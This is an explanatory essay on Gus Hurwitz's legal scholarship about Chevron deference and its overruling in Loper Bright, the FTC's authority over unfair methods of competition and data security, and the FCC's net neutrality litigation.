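# Gus Hurwitz on Chevron, Agency Power and the Regulation of AI

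## Chevron, its overruling, and where Hurwitz stands

Justin (Gus) Hurwitz is an American legal scholar who writes on administrative law, antitrust and the regulation of technology. Before law school he worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and from 2007 to 2010 he was a trial attorney in the telecommunications and media section of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He later became a full professor at the University of Nebraska and the founding director of its Governance & Technology Center. He now directs the law and economics programs at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank in Portland, Oregon, according to ICLE's *Gus Hurwitz* page. He is also a senior fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's law school and academic director of its Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition. According to his biography at the Federalist Society, a network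 of conservative and libertarian lawyers, he has recently worked on an AI standardization initiative with Seoul National University.

Much of Hurwitz's writing concerns whether a judge has to accept an agency's reading of a vague law. From 1984 to 2024, judges often did have to, under the rule lawyers call Chevron deference. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024, in Loper Bright. An agency that wants to regulate AI under existing law may have to rely on the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 or the Communications Act of 1934, so it matters a good deal whether courts or agencies decide what those laws mean.

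### From statute to regulation

A federal agency has only the power that Congress gives it. A statute assigns the agency a task and usually lets it act by writing general rules (rulemaking), deciding individual cases (adjudication), or both. A company harmed by a rule can sue and argue that Congress never authorized the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs most such suits.

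In *The Future is Loper Bright*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Dudley (2025), who once headed the White House office that reviews regulations, divided the work of a rule-writing agency into staying within its statutory authority, working out the facts, and choosing a policy. The dispute over Chevron concerns only statutory authority. On facts and policy, the APA still requires judges to defer to agencies, as it did under Chevron. Judges overturn a policy choice if it is arbitrary or capricious, and a factual finding in a formal proceeding if it lacks substantial evidence.

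Chevron began as a dispute over the meaning of "stationary source." In amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress told states to require a permit from anyone who built or modified a stationary source of air pollution, but it did not say whether a source was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant. Suppose a factory installs a boiler that pollutes more than the old one, and cuts emissions from a furnace by the same amount. The boiler needs a permit if each piece of equipment is a source, but not if the whole plant is one source, because the plant's total emissions have not risen. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed states to treat a whole plant as one source, as though it sat under a single bubble, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the regulation in court.

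The Supreme Court told judges to handle such a case in two steps. At step one, the judge uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress directly addressed the precise question. If it did, the agency's opinion is irrelevant. If it didn't, the judge goes on to step two and asks only whether the agency's reading is permissible, accepting a permissible reading even if the judge would have read the statute differently. The justices found no clear answer on "stationary source" and held that the bubble was permissible, so the EPA won, even though it had changed its mind over the years. By the same logic, a later EPA could have gone back to counting each piece of equipment and won again.

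### How the doctrine grew and shrank

The justices who decided *Chevron* did not think it was a landmark case. Hurwitz (2023), in *Chevron and Administrative Antitrust, Redux*, follows the legal historian Thomas Merrill in crediting its rise to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies. The Supreme Court then spent years working out when the rule applied. In *United States v. Mead* (2001), it held that an agency could claim deference only if Congress had given it power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power to adopt the reading in dispute. This mostly limited deference to rules adopted after public notice and comment and decisions reached in formal adjudication.

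The Court's next decisions gave broad latitude to agencies that met the condition. Brand X (2005) let them override a court's earlier reading of an ambiguous statute. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Court held that an agency changing its policy must give good reasons for the new one but need not prove it better than the old. City of Arlington v. FCC (2013) extended Chevron deference to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. Hurwitz reads these cases as together letting an agency settle the unclear limits of its own authority, and letting the next administration settle them differently.

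The Supreme Court began to retreat from Chevron almost at once. In Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA (2014), it ruled against a regulation on greenhouse gases, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the justices expect Congress to speak clearly when it hands an agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. In Encino Motorcars v. Navarro (2016), the Court denied deference to an agency that had not properly explained why it reversed a regulation people relied on. After 2016 the Court never again deferred to an agency under Chevron, although the lower courts still had to apply it.

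In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court then gave Scalia's expectation a name, the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to issue a rule of vast economic and political significance. The EPA regulation in that case would have cost billions of dollars and closed dozens of coal-fired plants. Hurwitz explains that under the doctrine, an agency could offer a reasonable reading of a truly ambiguous statute, pass both steps of Chevron, and still lose because the rule was too significant to rest on vague wording. He thought the doctrine might do more to address the worries about Chevron than overruling it would.

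### What Loper Bright decided

The case that ended Chevron was about who pays for observers on herring boats. Federal law allows the National Marine Fisheries Service to require observers on fishing boats and makes some groups of boats pay for them, but Congress did not specify who pays in the Atlantic herring fishery. The agency decided that the boats would pay. It estimated that an observer could cost $710 a day and reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent. Two appeals courts upheld the rule, and the D.C. Circuit did so expressly because the statute left some doubt and the agency's interpretation was reasonable.

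In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that courts may not defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. Roberts relied on the APA, in which Congress told reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" and set lenient tests for reviewing facts and policy but not legal questions. Judges must now use independent judgment to find the best reading of a statute and cannot accept an agency's reading just because it is permissible. The Court threw out both judgments and sent the cases back without deciding who should pay the observers.

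Agencies keep some influence over that judgment. Under Skidmore v. Swift (1944), an agency's interpretation does not bind a judge, but she may give it weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Roberts added that an interpretation can be especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

Express delegation gives agencies more room, because sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress meant the agency to choose. Roberts described three forms. Congress may tell an agency to define a term, as it did when it left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define a "substantial safety hazard" by regulation. It may let an agency fill in the details of a scheme. Or it may use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned its way to a decision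 within them.

Roberts also preserved earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, including the bubble ruling itself. The judges' reliance on Chevron is not enough reason to overturn them.

*Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement by Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) to their casebook, reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's dissent. Roberts thought many gaps in statutes are accidental and so are no evidence that Congress wanted an agency to fill them. Kagan disagreed with Roberts because she thought Congress knows its statutes will have gaps and would usually rather have them filled by people who understand the subject and answer to an elected president. She gave the example of a law ordering "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" at the Grand Canyon. Someone has to decide how many sightseeing flights that allows, and dictionary definitions don't provide the answer.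 She also pointed out that the APA specifies no standard of review for legal questions, so a judge who checks that an agency's reading is reasonable has, in her view, decided the question of law.

The textual point is fair. Roberts answers it mainly from history, arguing that judges had always decided such questions for themselves and that Congress would have said so if it wanted a change. The canyon example hurts his position less than it first seems to, since a judge today could treat "substantial restoration" as flexible wording and leave the flight count to the agency. How much Loper Bright changed depends on how often judges are willing to read statutes this way.

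### The courts in 2025 and 2026

In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) classified 91 decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. Judges agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57 percent, though the rate varied widely depending on how the court resolved the case. A 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker had put the figure at 77 percent under Chevron, and at 56 percent where agencies got only Skidmore respect.

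| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency's reading prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron ruling settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 (55%) |

Once a judge finds a delegation, the agency nearly always wins. Some of that gap may arise because a judge who already thinks the agency is right can easily say that Congress left the choice to it. Skidmore respect seems to matter little. Judges drew on it in 15 of the 49 cases in the last row, and agencies won eight.

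Dudley cites a survey in which agencies fared much worse, with lower courts striking down new rules almost 84 percent of the time. The two figures probably measure different things. Goodwin and Holm counted any case in which a court seriously engaged with Loper Bright, and some of those concerned the meaning of phrases such as "crime of child abuse" rather than a major new regulation. Neither figure isolates the effect of the ruling. *The Curtain Falls on Chevron*, an essay on the decision, points out that win rates miss changes in which cases people bring and in how closely agencies follow their statutes.

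Delegation also has limits, and in Rutherford v. United States, in the spring of 2026, the Supreme Court found that the U.S. Sentencing Commission had exceeded them. The commission had counted certain changes in sentencing law that do not apply to past sentences among the "extraordinary and compelling" reasons to release a prisoner early. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cited Loper Bright for the principle that the commission may give the statute meaning only within boundaries Congress has set and courts identify, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that supports Loper Bright.

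In the appeals courts, old regulations have proved less secure than old rulings. In 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to defer to the Federal Reserve's Chevron-era cap of 21 cents on the fee for a card payment, and the cap was struck down. The challenger, Corner Post, could sue so late because of a separate Supreme Court decision. *After Chevron*, by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, explains that the time limit for challenging a rule now starts when the rule injures the plaintiff, however old the rule is. The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, sided with the Energy Department over efficiency standards for gas appliances. The losing side has asked the Supreme Court whether judges may still defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts. If they may, much of the old practice could return under another name. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the challengers, according to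 its page *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026).

The demand for clear authorization also applies to presidents. According to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court in review* (2026), the justices held by six votes to three in Learning Resources v. Trump that an emergency powers act does not authorize tariffs, and Roberts called the government's reading a "transformative expansion" of presidential authority. That phrase resembles the language of the major questions cases. The ruling fits Hurwitz's guess that the doctrine would be a stronger constraint than the end of Chevron, though one tariff case is weak evidence. But the president gained power over independent commissions. Hickman and colleagues report that on June 29, 2026, the Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect commission members from dismissal without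 cause.

### Predicting deference and approving of it

In 2014 Hurwitz published two articles on antitrust and agencies, one of which argued that courts would probably defer to the Federal Trade Commission's reading of its own competition statute. Rohit Chopra and Lina Khan, who both wanted the commission to use its power under that statute more boldly, later cited the articles. Hurwitz describes the articles' argument as "descriptive, not normative", though readers can easily mistake him for a defender of Chevron. He was predicting what judges would do with the precedents they had, and in 2013, after Fox and City of Arlington, they seemed likely to side with the agency.

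Hurwitz opposed the Federal Communications Commission's attempts to impose net neutrality, but he expected the D.C. Circuit to defer to the commission's view of its authority. Most other critics of the rules believed that the statute plainly gave the commission no such authority. In January 2014 the court accepted the commission's view of its authority but rejected the rules on another ground.

By 2023 Hurwitz had changed his forecast to reflect newer precedents, and he expected the Supreme Court to resist any agency that tried to remake antitrust law. His own preferences are clearer in other writing. The National Security Institute at George Mason University lists an op-ed he wrote that year, titled "What's an agency to do? That's for Congress to say". In his look back at the 2014 articles, he describes the Court's retreat from deference as judges correcting their own failure to make the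 other branches do their jobs.

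## The FTC and unfair methods of competition

Two federal agencies enforce American antitrust law. The Justice Department takes companies to court under the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914, and judges have interpreted those short statutes over more than a century of cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has five commissioners, also enforces its own statute, the FTC Act. Section 5 of that act bans "unfair methods of competition" and, separately, "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Congress has never defined the first phrase. If the FTC could define it, the agency could write competition law for the whole economy.

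Around 2010, as some FTC commissioners began pushing for bolder use of Section 5, nearly all antitrust lawyers assumed that courts would not give the agency Chevron deference on the meaning of "unfair methods of competition." In *Chevron and the Limits of Administrative Antitrust*, Hurwitz (2014) called this assumption folk knowledge and argued that it was wrong.

### A phrase left vague on purpose

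Congress created the FTC in 1914 partly because it thought the courts were too lenient. Three years earlier, in Standard Oil, the Supreme Court had adopted the rule of reason, under which a judge condemns a business practice only if it restrains trade unreasonably. A Senate committee considered listing the unfair practices it wanted to stop, but decided to let the new commission determine them. The drafters added the word "methods" so that judges would not confuse the new offense with "unfair competition," an older legal term for misleading buyers about whose goods they were buying.

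Hurwitz found it hard to imagine a statute better suited to Chevron. Its words are ambiguous, and its history shows that Congress wanted the agency to resolve the ambiguity. That history could still help the FTC after Loper Bright, since a judge might read it as evidence that Congress delegated the choice to the agency, an argument Hurwitz did not need to make in 2014.

He did need to show that the FTC could make law, because only agencies with that power received deference. Section 5 describes individual cases. The power to make rules comes from Section 6(g), a short clause in a list of the commission's other powers. Before 1962 the FTC sometimes indicated that it could not use the clause to regulate business conduct, but in National Petroleum Refiners v. FTC (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that it could. Two years later Congress passed the Magnuson-Moss Act, which imposed extra procedures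 on rules about unfair or deceptive practices but not on rules about methods of competition. In 1980, after the FTC had tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, Congress tightened the procedures for consumer protection rules and again added none for competition rules.

Hurwitz took this restraint as a sign that Congress accepted the 1973 ruling, but the wording of the Magnuson-Moss Act does not establish that. The Act says it does not affect "any authority" the FTC has to make competition rules, which preserves a power without confirming that it exists. Hurwitz himself reported in 2023 that the House believed the agency had no such power and the Senate believed it did.

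### The objections he rejected

The antitrust scholar Daniel Crane wrote the fullest account of why courts would not defer, and Hurwitz spends much of the article answering him. Crane sees the FTC as an enforcer of antitrust norms with no power to create them. Hurwitz replies that Petroleum Refiners settled the point and that textbooks use the case to teach it.

A related objection was that the FTC rarely writes competition rules and instead works through individual cases. Hurwitz answered that deference also covered interpretations adopted in formal adjudication. In SEC v. Chenery (1947), the Supreme Court had accepted that some problems are too varied for a general rule. Hurwitz conceded that a position the FTC first took in a legal brief or in a statement attached to a settlement would probably receive no deference.

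Lawyers also pointed out that the FTC shares antitrust with the Justice Department, and that courts hesitate to defer when two agencies administer one statute. Hurwitz thought this confused two laws. Section 5's ban on unfair methods does not mention the Sherman Act, and judges later read the Sherman Act into it. He also thought those earlier rulings did not bind the agency, since Brand X allowed it to override them. That last argument no longer holds because the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in 2024.

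Crane's most interesting objection was that defining "unfair" case by case looks like making common law, a role judges are protective of. Hurwitz relied here on American Electric Power v. Connecticut (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress had displaced judge-made law on greenhouse gases by giving the subject to the EPA. He later wrote that he had probably read too much into the case.

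### The dentists and the losses of the 1980s

The precedent most often cited against Hurwitz was FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists (1986), about dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers. The Supreme Court said that courts identify the governing legal standard but should give the FTC's judgment "some deference." Lawyers took this to mean that judges decide for themselves what Section 5 means.

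Hurwitz pointed to the rest of the paragraph, where the justices called unfairness an elusive standard that covers practices the FTC finds contrary to public policy, and said the agency's decision must stand or fall on the legal rationale it had chosen. The FTC had chosen the Sherman Act, so the Court asked whether the facts showed a Sherman Act violation. On his reading, the agency picks the standard and the court checks whether the facts meet it, which is roughly how Chevron works. He added that the lower court had heard the case before Chevron was decided and that the FTC had never asked for deference.

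Hurwitz's point about timing is persuasive, but the rest of his argument is strained. Courts routinely hold an agency to the reasons it gave, but that rule limits the agency and does not imply that judges must accept its view of the law. The sentence Hurwitz tried to explain away is also close to what Loper Bright now requires.

He traced the profession's mistake to a series of FTC defeats in the appeals courts. In Ethyl, a case about makers of gasoline additives, the FTC argued that companies could break Section 5 without any agreement if their separate practices helped keep prices uniform and high. In 1984, months before Chevron, the Second Circuit rejected the agency's test, wrote its own and ruled against the FTC. The court wanted evidence of anticompetitive intent, or at least the lack of a legitimate business reason, so that companies would have "an inkling as to what they can lawfully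 do."

After these losses the FTC mostly confined itself to conduct the Sherman Act already covered. Antitrust law was also turning toward economic analysis, which suggested that many practices once thought unfair help consumers. Because the FTC relied on settled antitrust law, it had no reason to ask for deference, and in one later case it told the court in its brief to review the legal questions afresh. Hurwitz thinks the FTC didn't seek deference partly because a generation of its lawyers had learned from the defeats that courts would not defer, and didn't notice when administrative law changed.

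### Why he thought the FTC should not have the power

Hurwitz was alarmed by his own conclusion that a court applying Chevron would accept almost any reading of Section 5 with some connection to competition, even one that made no economic sense. The FTC might condemn any conduct that harmed anyone in the same market.

His larger worry was that courts would seldom get the chance to object. The FTC can open a case if it has reason to believe a company broke Section 5, without saying whether it relies on ordinary antitrust law or something broader. The company usually goes first before an administrative law judge and then before the commissioners, who upheld every complaint their staff brought in the nineteen years to 2014. Only then can it reach an independent court. Most companies settle, often accepting twenty years of audits or oversight. Settlements contain little reasoning, so other companies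 learn little about the law and Congress learns little about the agency. If courts deferred to the FTC, companies would have even less reason to fight, because they would expect to lose in court too.

Hurwitz thought the best defense for a company that fought the FTC was that the agency had not given fair notice of what it prohibited. The company could also argue that the agency had mislabeled an "act or practice" as a "method," because acts and practices are subject to stricter procedures and a consumer-injury test. Anyone worried about how the FTC might later read Section 5 could file objections whenever the agency asked for comments, because a court might overturn a decision that ignored those objections.

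Some commissioners wanted the FTC to limit itself with a policy statement. Hurwitz expected little from one, because an agency can drop a policy statement about as easily as it adopts it. The FTC issued a statement in 2015, promising to be guided by consumer welfare and to use a test similar to the rule of reason. A new majority withdrew it in 2021, soon after Lina Khan became chair.

That left Congress, and Hurwitz thought the easiest and arguably best remedy was a law tying unfair methods of competition to the Sherman and Clayton Acts as courts interpret them. Congress could also extend the consumer injury test to methods of competition, or deny the FTC deference, altogether or only for interpretations adopted in individual cases. It could require the Justice Department's agreement before the FTC changed its interpretation, or apply the Magnuson-Moss procedures to competition rules. For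 settlements, he suggested that Congress allow only terms backed by established law, or make a settlement unenforceable unless the FTC completed a matching rule within, say, eighteen months. He also raised the possibility of exempting competition law from Chevron.

Several of these proposals would push the FTC toward writing rules, although in his later work he is skeptical of its power to do so. He could consistently prefer open rulemaking to private settlements and still doubt that Congress had authorized it.

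### From prediction to warning

The companion article, Administrative Antitrust, also from 2014, explained why the Supreme Court might welcome a larger role for agencies. Hurwitz later summarized the justices as bringing antitrust closer to ordinary administrative law while also moving it out of the courts. In 2011 they had refused to treat tax law as an exception to the usual rules on deference to agencies, and he expected antitrust to lose its special status too. In Trinko and Credit Suisse they had held that regulation of an industry can leave little or no room for antitrust suits. In linkLine, Chief Justice Roberts asked how a judge or jury could determine a "fair price," and an expert agency looked like a way to keep such questions out of court.

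Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, and Lina Khan used the argument for a purpose Hurwitz did not share. In The Case for "Unfair Methods of Competition" Rulemaking (2020), they argued that rules would be clearer than case-by-case antitrust and would spare the agency long trials with competing expert witnesses. They also wrote that such rules would be eligible for Chevron deference, which followed if Hurwitz was right about the law in 2014. Hurwitz objected to the power on policy grounds, and Chopra and Khan disagreed with him about the policy.

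By 2023 he thought they were too late, although he stood by his analysis of the older cases. He changed his forecast partly because of the major questions doctrine. He also thought it possible, even likely, that today's Supreme Court would refuse to find a broad rulemaking power in a clause as thin as Section 6(g). His main reason came from antitrust itself. The justices had liked the idea of agencies because they hoped for clearer and steadier rules, and an FTC that set out to remake the law would make the rules less clear and less steady.

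He supported this by comparing errors. In The Limits of Antitrust (1984), Frank Easterbrook had asked whether the mistakes of courts or those of markets do more harm, and which are easier to correct. Hurwitz compared courts with agencies instead, and asked whether an agency's mistakes in competition law are likely to be corrected. The next administration might reverse the policy, but then the law changes with elections, as labor law and net neutrality rules have. The other possibility is that Congress steps in, but it had failed to do so on net neutrality for nearly two decades.

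This shows that agency errors are a problem, but Hurwitz says much less about how long court errors last. One of his own sources from 2014 notes that the Supreme Court took 96 years to abandon its automatic ban on agreements that set minimum resale prices. A business might well prefer a bad rule it can plan around to one that changes every four years, but someone harmed by the bad rule might not. Courts compare favorably with agencies only if stability matters a great deal, as Hurwitz believes it does in antitrust.

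### Pizza, not donuts

Hurwitz still thought the FTC could go somewhat beyond the Sherman Act. He argued that the agency's extra power should be like the crust of a pizza, made from the same dough as the rest and baked with it, rather than like a donut, a separate thing with a hole where antitrust law would be. In practice, this means asking whether a new use of Section 5 follows the principles behind existing antitrust law, above all protecting consumers.

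If a pipe maker writes to its only rival proposing that both raise prices, and the rival ignores the letter, the Sherman Act's ban on collusion does not apply because there was no agreement. Hurwitz would let the FTC act under Section 5, because the letter was an attempt to do what antitrust law forbids. Courts had hardly tested even this modest use of Section 5. He cites the FTC's case against the pipe-fittings maker McWane as an example that an appeals court upheld, but he reports in his 2014 article that an administrative judge rejected the claim that McWane had invited collusion, and that the FTC's staff did not appeal that ruling.

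Hurwitz predicted that the Supreme Court would not let the FTC use its authority over "unfair methods of competition" to regulate labor practices broadly. He pointed to the rule the FTC had proposed in January 2023, which would forbid nearly every employer in the country from using noncompete agreements. These agreements stop workers from joining or starting a rival business, and some of them may well harm competition. But a ban on all of them would drop the usual inquiry into a particular agreement's effects. It would also reach into employment, for which Congress has written separate laws and created a separate agency.

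### The noncompete rule in court

The FTC adopted a rule in April 2024 that banned almost all new noncompetes and voided most existing ones. The agency estimated that noncompetes bound about 30 million workers. Ryan, a tax services firm in Dallas, sued the same day the FTC adopted the rule.

In August 2024, Judge Ada Brown set the rule aside nationwide in Ryan v. FTC. She held that Section 6(g) lets the FTC make housekeeping rules but not rules regulating methods of competition, and noted that Congress had set no penalty for breaking rules made under that section. She also found the rule arbitrary and capricious because the FTC had not justified such a broad ban or properly considered narrower ones.

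Her main argument is close to that of Thomas Merrill, the historian of Chevron. Years earlier, Merrill and Kathryn Watts had argued that, under a convention Congress once followed, a grant of rulemaking power authorized binding rules only if the statute also set a sanction for violating them. Section 6(g) sets none. On this view, Petroleum Refiners was wrongly decided, and a judge can reach that conclusion through ordinary statutory interpretation, without the major questions doctrine or any theory about antitrust.

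A judge in Pennsylvania thought the FTC probably did have the power to make the noncompete rule and declined to block it. Another, in Florida, accepted that the agency could make some competition rules but thought this one too significant to rest on such general wording. The higher courts never resolved the conflict. In September 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, dropped its appeals and accepted the Texas ruling, saying it would challenge noncompetes case by case.

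Hurwitz correctly predicted the result, and he had named both the weakness of Petroleum Refiners and the major questions doctrine as threats. The rulings are weaker evidence for the explanation he considered his own, that judges would resist because the FTC was making antitrust law less stable. The Texas court based its decision on the text and structure of the statute. If that decision is correct, even a cautious competition rule would fail, so the pizza test would apply only to individual cases and matter less than he hoped.

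### The "common law" of data security

Hurwitz's oldest complaint about the FTC concerns its reliance on individual cases. The agency has handled data security, and more recently AI, mostly by bringing complaints against one company at a time under the other half of Section 5, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It began bringing data security cases in the 1990s because Congress had passed no general law on the subject. By the time of Hurwitz's 2015 lecture slides, *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity*, it had brought more than a hundred such cases and settled almost all of them. The agency called the results a common law and told companies to look to them for guidance.

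Solove and Hartzog (2014) defended a similar description of the agency's privacy cases in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*. Lawyers who advise companies study the settlements much as they would precedents, so in practice the settlements function as case law.

Hurwitz objected that common law develops when parties with a real dispute bring close cases to a neutral judge, who hears many of them and explains each decision. In a settlement, the FTC drafts the complaint and negotiates the terms, and no judge tests its theory. Solove and Hartzog may be right that lawyers study these settlements carefully, but a company can do so because it fears the FTC, whether or not the settlement states the law correctly.

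He also thought the method failed to tell companies what the law required. At a hearing in a suit by LabMD, a medical laboratory, a federal judge complained that the FTC's only answer to a company asking for guidance was "you are not supposed to do what you did." Wyndham, a hotel company that hackers had breached, raised the same problem in the Third Circuit. In its brief, the FTC (2014) claimed Chevron deference for its reading of Section 5 and said businesses had fair notice of their duty to take reasonable precautions. The judges agreed with Wyndham that earlier settlements were little help in understanding what Section 5 specifically required.

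Hurwitz's slides quote that passage, but Wyndham lost the appeal. Because the judges were interpreting the statute for themselves, they held that the company was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, and that it had received that notice. With the end of Chevron, judges always interpret statutes for themselves. The FTC therefore loses deference, but Hurwitz's complaint that the agency never explained its own reading may also be weaker.

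LabMD won its challenge in 2018, when the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against the laboratory because the order required a reasonable security program without saying what the program had to contain. The court ruled on the order and did not decide whether LabMD had had fair notice. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, an article on the FTC's data security cases, suggests that companies could comment on complaints and settlements to press the agency to explain what "reasonable" means.

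Hurwitz wanted the FTC to spend less effort on punishment, since most companies want good security but don't know how to achieve it. He later proposed that it treat the lack of any data security policy as an unfair practice, which would at least give companies a duty they could understand in advance. He also suggested requiring or strongly encouraging insurance, because insurers see many breaches and can teach their customers what works. In *Cyberensuring Security*, Hurwitz (2016) went further and argued for strict liability, under which a company would pay for a breach however careful it had been. Nobody would then have to decide afterwards what reasonable security had meant.

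## The FCC, net neutrality and the effect of deference on Congress

In 2014 Hurwitz could only guess how judges would treat a bold competition rule from the FTC, because the agency had written hardly any competition rules. He had better evidence about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had repeatedly asked courts to accept new readings of the same statute.

The FCC regulates telephone, cable, satellite and broadcasting companies. It has tried several times to impose net neutrality, the principle that a company selling internet access should treat all lawful traffic alike. Under its strictest rules, a provider such as Comcast could not block a website, slow it down, or favor one video service over another for payment.

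The FCC's power to do this depends on two definitions that Congress added to the Communications Act in 1996. A company provides a "telecommunications service" if it charges the public to transmit information that users choose, without changing that information. Such a company is a common carrier, like a telephone company, and under Title II of the act it must charge just and reasonable rates and not discriminate unreasonably. An "information service" offers the ability to store, retrieve or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications." The FCC has much less power over these services, which fall under Title I. Internet access resembles both, because a provider carries data unchanged between a customer and Netflix, which lets the customer retrieve films stored on Netflix's computers.

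### One statute, opposite readings

In 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable as an information service only. The challengers in Brand X thought that cable companies were also selling transmission over the line to the customer's home. In 2005 the Supreme Court found that "offering" could mean either the finished product a customer sees or the transmission inside it, and deferred to the FCC. Justice Scalia dissented because he thought it "perfectly clear" that the companies were offering telecommunications, as Galloway, Moelter and colleagues (2024) recall in *Will the Supreme Court's Loper Bright Decision Change How the 6th Circuit...*

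The FCC then tried to enforce neutrality without treating providers as common carriers. In 2008 it issued an order against Comcast after a complaint that the company had secretly slowed peer-to-peer file sharing. The D.C. Circuit rejected the order in 2010, in an opinion by Judge David Tatel. The FCC had acknowledged that it had no express authority over a provider's network management, and the court held that the general clause the agency relied on was not enough to authorize the order.

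The agency turned next to Section 706 of the 1996 law, in which Congress told it to encourage the deployment of advanced telecommunications. The FCC had decided in 1998 that this section gave it no independent regulatory power, but reversed itself in 2010. It reasoned that neutral networks encourage new online services, which attract more users, whose demand encourages providers to build better networks. In Verizon v. FCC (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted the new reading of Section 706 but struck down the bans on blocking and unreasonable discrimination because they treated providers as common carriers, which the act forbids for an information service. The judges hinted that the FCC could succeed with a looser standard requiring a provider's dealings to be "commercially reasonable."

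The FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, proposed that standard in May 2014. In November President Obama publicly called on the agency to use Title II instead, and in February 2015 it did, by three votes to two. The order banned blocking, slowing and paid priority, but the FCC chose not to apply thirty sections of Title II. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the agency and upheld the order in 2016. Under President Trump, the FCC again classified internet access as an information service in late 2017, and the same court deferred again in 2019. In April 2024, under President Biden, the agency returned to Title II.

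### What Hurwitz wanted from the FCC

In Verizon, the court deferred to the FCC on Section 706, as Hurwitz had forecast. *Net Neutrality* (Hurwitz, 2015) later described the FCC's reading of the section as "supportable" under Chevron and urged the agency to use it. Hurwitz wanted the FCC to publish general guidelines about conduct that concerned it, then act quickly against particular companies under the "commercially reasonable" standard.

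This sounds like the case-by-case method he disliked at the FTC. Guidelines would at least have given companies some warning, but "commercially reasonable" is hardly more precise than the "reasonable" data security standard that he said left them guessing.

Hurwitz thought a flat ban on prioritizing traffic would protect one kind of innovation but harm another, because some new services may depend on equal treatment and others on priority. He also argued that giving some traffic priority can improve the performance of the rest because of how networks manage congestion. In a 2017 op-ed quoted in ICLE's *Gus Hurwitz on Net Neutrality*, he called the net neutrality rules "pure rent seeking" by online companies that wanted to hinder potential competitors.

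He predicted that courts would probably reject the 2015 order. He argued mainly that Congress would not have given the FCC authority over the whole internet in such unclear terms, relying on the Supreme Court's recent demand for clear statements on questions of great significance. He also thought the FCC needed stronger factual support for abandoning its earlier position, and that it had ignored evidence that unequal treatment can help consumers. *Amicus Curiae Brief of International Center for Law & Economics* (Hurwitz, Manne and Sperry, 2015) supported the challengers in the D.C. Circuit. In its summary of the brief, ICLE quotes Wheeler's description of the internet as "[t]he most powerful network ever known to Man."

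The court upheld the order anyway. In *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2017), the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the judges defending that decision wrote that the order was within the FCC's authority and that its wisdom was not their concern. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented on grounds much like Hurwitz's. Hurwitz's 2015 forecast was wrong because the court again deferred to the FCC.

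### The first ruling without deference

Internet providers challenged the 2024 order in several appeals courts, and a judicial panel sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit. That August the court suspended the rules because they probably raised a major question that Congress had not clearly authorized the FCC to decide. In 2025 the court set the rules aside on the simpler ground that internet access is an information service, and left the major questions issue undecided (*In re MCP No. 185*).

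The providers said Brand X settled the matter, since in Loper Bright the Supreme Court had preserved its earlier Chevron rulings. Judge Richard Griffin disagreed, writing that the Court had preserved its approval of specific agency actions, and that the action in Brand X was the 2002 order. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) concludes that an old order may be safe while a new one resting on the same legal theory is not.

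Griffin then relied on the words "offering of a capability." He reasoned that a provider need not store or process anything itself if it gives customers the ability to retrieve what others have stored. The FCC objected that a telephone company would then provide an information service too, since a caller retrieves information from a friend. Griffin answered that "information" means knowledge recorded in some medium, such as data on a computer, and not a thought in someone's head. He also pointed out that Congress had declared in the same 1996 law that the internet should remain "unfettered" by regulation. The FCC's own history also weakened its case, since the information-service reading had been in force for all but three of the previous 28 years, as another judge on the court had noted.

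The part of the ruling on mobile internet matters more for agencies that rely on express delegation. Mobile providers are common carriers if their service connects with "the public switched network," a term Congress told the FCC to define by regulation. The FCC had defined it to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers. The judges held that the term meant the telephone network when Congress wrote it in 1993, and that the FCC could not update it to suit new technology. They may be right about 1993, but if judges fix a term's meaning before asking what Congress left to the agency, the agency has little power to define it.

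The best reading of the main definitions is also less obvious than Griffin made it seem. In *Net Neutrality, and Other FCC Initiatives Jeopardized Post-Chevron*, Lyons (2024) favors the providers' reading but notes that the Ninth Circuit adopted the opposite one in 2000 and that the D.C. Circuit later suggested it would have done the same without Chevron. Another court might well have kept the 2024 rules. The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and in August public interest groups said they would not appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*.

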